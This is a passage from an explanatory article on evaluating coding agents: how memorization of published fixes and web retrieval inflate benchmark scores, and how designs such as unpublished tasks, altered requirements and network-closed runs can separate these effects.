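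Meeus and colleagues used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and chose functions with distinctive logic, so these rates can't be used to correct the RECREATIONWORLD audit. The further training may also have made the second model a better programmer overall, which would explain some of the matches. But the study is good evidence that low text overlap doesn't rule out memorization.

### New and altered tasks

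A model can't have memorized a solution if the task and its solution first appeared after the model's training ended, so Liu and colleagues compare DoGBench scores from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. A lower score on the newer tasks suggests memorization, but the newer tasks may also be harder, and a published cutoff may be inaccurate.

A model may also have trained on something similar to a new task. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) points out that developers try to remove copies of test questions from their training data, but that reworded versions with the same meaning are extremely hard to detect. For example, a bug reported this month may closely resemble one that another project fixed years ago. Applying the older fix takes some generalization, but less than working out the repair from scratch.

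Even limited exposure to a test during training can matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, and even one copy reduced the models' prediction error below the estimated limit for training on clean text alone. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

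Evaluators can alter known tasks instead of waiting for new ones. *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025) notes that small changes to a coding prompt can lower scores significantly. The drop suggests memorization only if the altered task is no harder than the original.

A useful way to alter a bug-repair task is to change the requirements so that the upstream fix is wrong. Suppose the upstream fix makes a date library report an error for February 30. The altered task could require the library to use the last valid day of the month instead, with new tests to match. If an agent still makes the library report an error, contrary to its instructions, it may be recalling the upstream fix. The evaluator can check for that mistake as well as compare scores.

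### A two-by-two design

An evaluator can estimate the effects of retrieval and memorization in one experiment by running an agent on public and new tasks, each with the network open and closed. A public task is one whose solution was online before the model's training ended, and a new task is one the evaluator wrote and never published. The scores below are invented.

| Network | Public tasks | New tasks |
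|---|---:|---:|
| Open | 80% | 58% |
| Closed | 65% | 55% |

The differences between the cells have different meanings:

| Comparison | Difference | What it suggests | Main assumption |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Public tasks, open minus closed | 15 points | The full retrieval effect | Only the network changes |
| New tasks, open minus closed | 3 points | The value of documentation and other general help | The solutions aren't online |
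| First difference minus second | 12 points | The value of looking up published solutions | General help is worth the same on both sets |
| Closed network, public minus new | 10 points | Memorization | The two sets are equally hard |

With the network open, the agent scores 22 points higher on public tasks than on new ones. Under these assumptions, 12 of those points come from looking up published solutions and the other 10 from memorization.

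This works only if the new tasks are unpublished. A bug fixed on GitHub last week is too recent for the model to have memorized, but an agent with internet access could still download the fix. The 3-point difference would then come partly from copied solutions.

The memorization estimate is the less reliable of the two because it compares scores on different tasks, and one set may be harder. One way to check is to run an older model whose training ended before any of the solutions appeared. If that model scores 44% on the public tasks and 40% on the new ones with the network closed, difficulty may explain 4 of the 10 points, leaving 6 for memorization. This assumes that the difference in difficulty affects both models equally, which may not be true if one is much stronger.

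Chance is also a bigger problem here. With 200 tasks in each set, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about ±9.6 points. With 500, it is about ±6 points.

Memory can also hide the effect of retrieval, because downloading a fix adds nothing to the score if the model can already produce it from memory. The 12 points measure what lookups added for this model, and another model's figure could be quite different on the same tasks.

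The 10 points may include both general familiarity with well-known projects and memory of particular fixes. Both are parametric knowledge, but only memory of a fix reveals the answer. An evaluator can separate them by writing some of the new tasks for the same projects as the public tasks and the rest for unfamiliar projects. The newer bugs in Liang and colleagues' study serve a similar purpose.

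### Why failure does not prove ignorance

A model may know something and still not produce it in a given run. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study's division of knowledge into three types. The model produces prompt-agnostic knowledge however the question is phrased, and prompt-sensitive knowledge only under certain prompts. A question is unanswerable for the model if no prompt produces a correct answer.

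A single failed attempt can't distinguish between the last two. OpenAI's audit allowed for this by letting GPT-5 vary its approach over 15 turns. A coding agent normally gets a bug report and a request to fix the bug, with no encouragement to recall the published patch. It may fail even though a more direct question would elicit the patch. Trying many prompts increases the risk that one contains a hint or produces a lucky guess.

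Some instructions discourage recall. ProgramBench (Yang et al.) tells agents to work from a program's observed behavior even if they recognize the program. This suits a test of reconstruction, but if the agent complies, its score will understate what the model remembers about the program.

Faults in the task can also make a knowledgeable model fail. After Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for the 18 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that had defeated every setup, all the leading systems solved 15 of them. The models could already write those programs, but the original instructions had left out what the tests required. OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. Of 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

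A closed environment may hinder the model if dependencies are missing, and so may a time limit. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit. The unfinished work passed in 65 of them, but the other 13 account for a large part of the model's roughly 33 failures. With more time, the model might have solved some of those tasks.

A failed agent run isn't enough to show that a model doesn't know something. Failure to answer repeated direct questions with varied wording would be better evidence, provided that similar questions do bring out facts the model is known to have learned. Even then, the model might have answered correctly if given a prompt the evaluator didn't try.

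### Whether the score matters when agents can search

Most coding agents in everyday use can search the web, which is a reason to doubt that closed-network scores matter much. Programmers look up documentation all the time, and an agent that does this well is more useful than one that has to rely on memory. A closed-network test doesn't measure that skill. Removing search can also change how models compare. In the FACTS tests, Claude 4.5 Opus was far behind GPT-5 on recall but close to it with search. A customer who always leaves search on might reasonably care only about the results with search.

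However, an open-network score on public tasks can be a poor guide to the same customer's results. A company's private code has no upstream fix on GitHub, so an agent that scores well by downloading fixes will do worse there. Closing the network prevents these downloads, but the agent can still benefit from fixes it memorized. Epoch AI warns that SWE-bench Verified has a high risk of contamination and that its results may not carry over well to closed-source projects. But Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to generalize to unseen code.

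What a model knows also affects how well it searches, because it has to decide when to look something up, choose search terms and recognize bad results. Jin and colleagues built a system that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it can answer a question unaided, and searches only when the model's confidence is low. This reduced retrieval costs by 7.1% while keeping the system's gains in accuracy. The approach works only if the model's confidence reflects what it knows, and testing that requires having the model answer questions without search.

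For a customer with private code and web access, the most relevant score in the two-by-two table is the one for new tasks with the network open, which is 58% in the invented example. The usual open-network score on public tasks would overstate this by 22 points, and the closed-network score on public tasks by 7. The closed-network score on new tasks, 55%, comes closest and is also the one to use if the agent will have to work offline.
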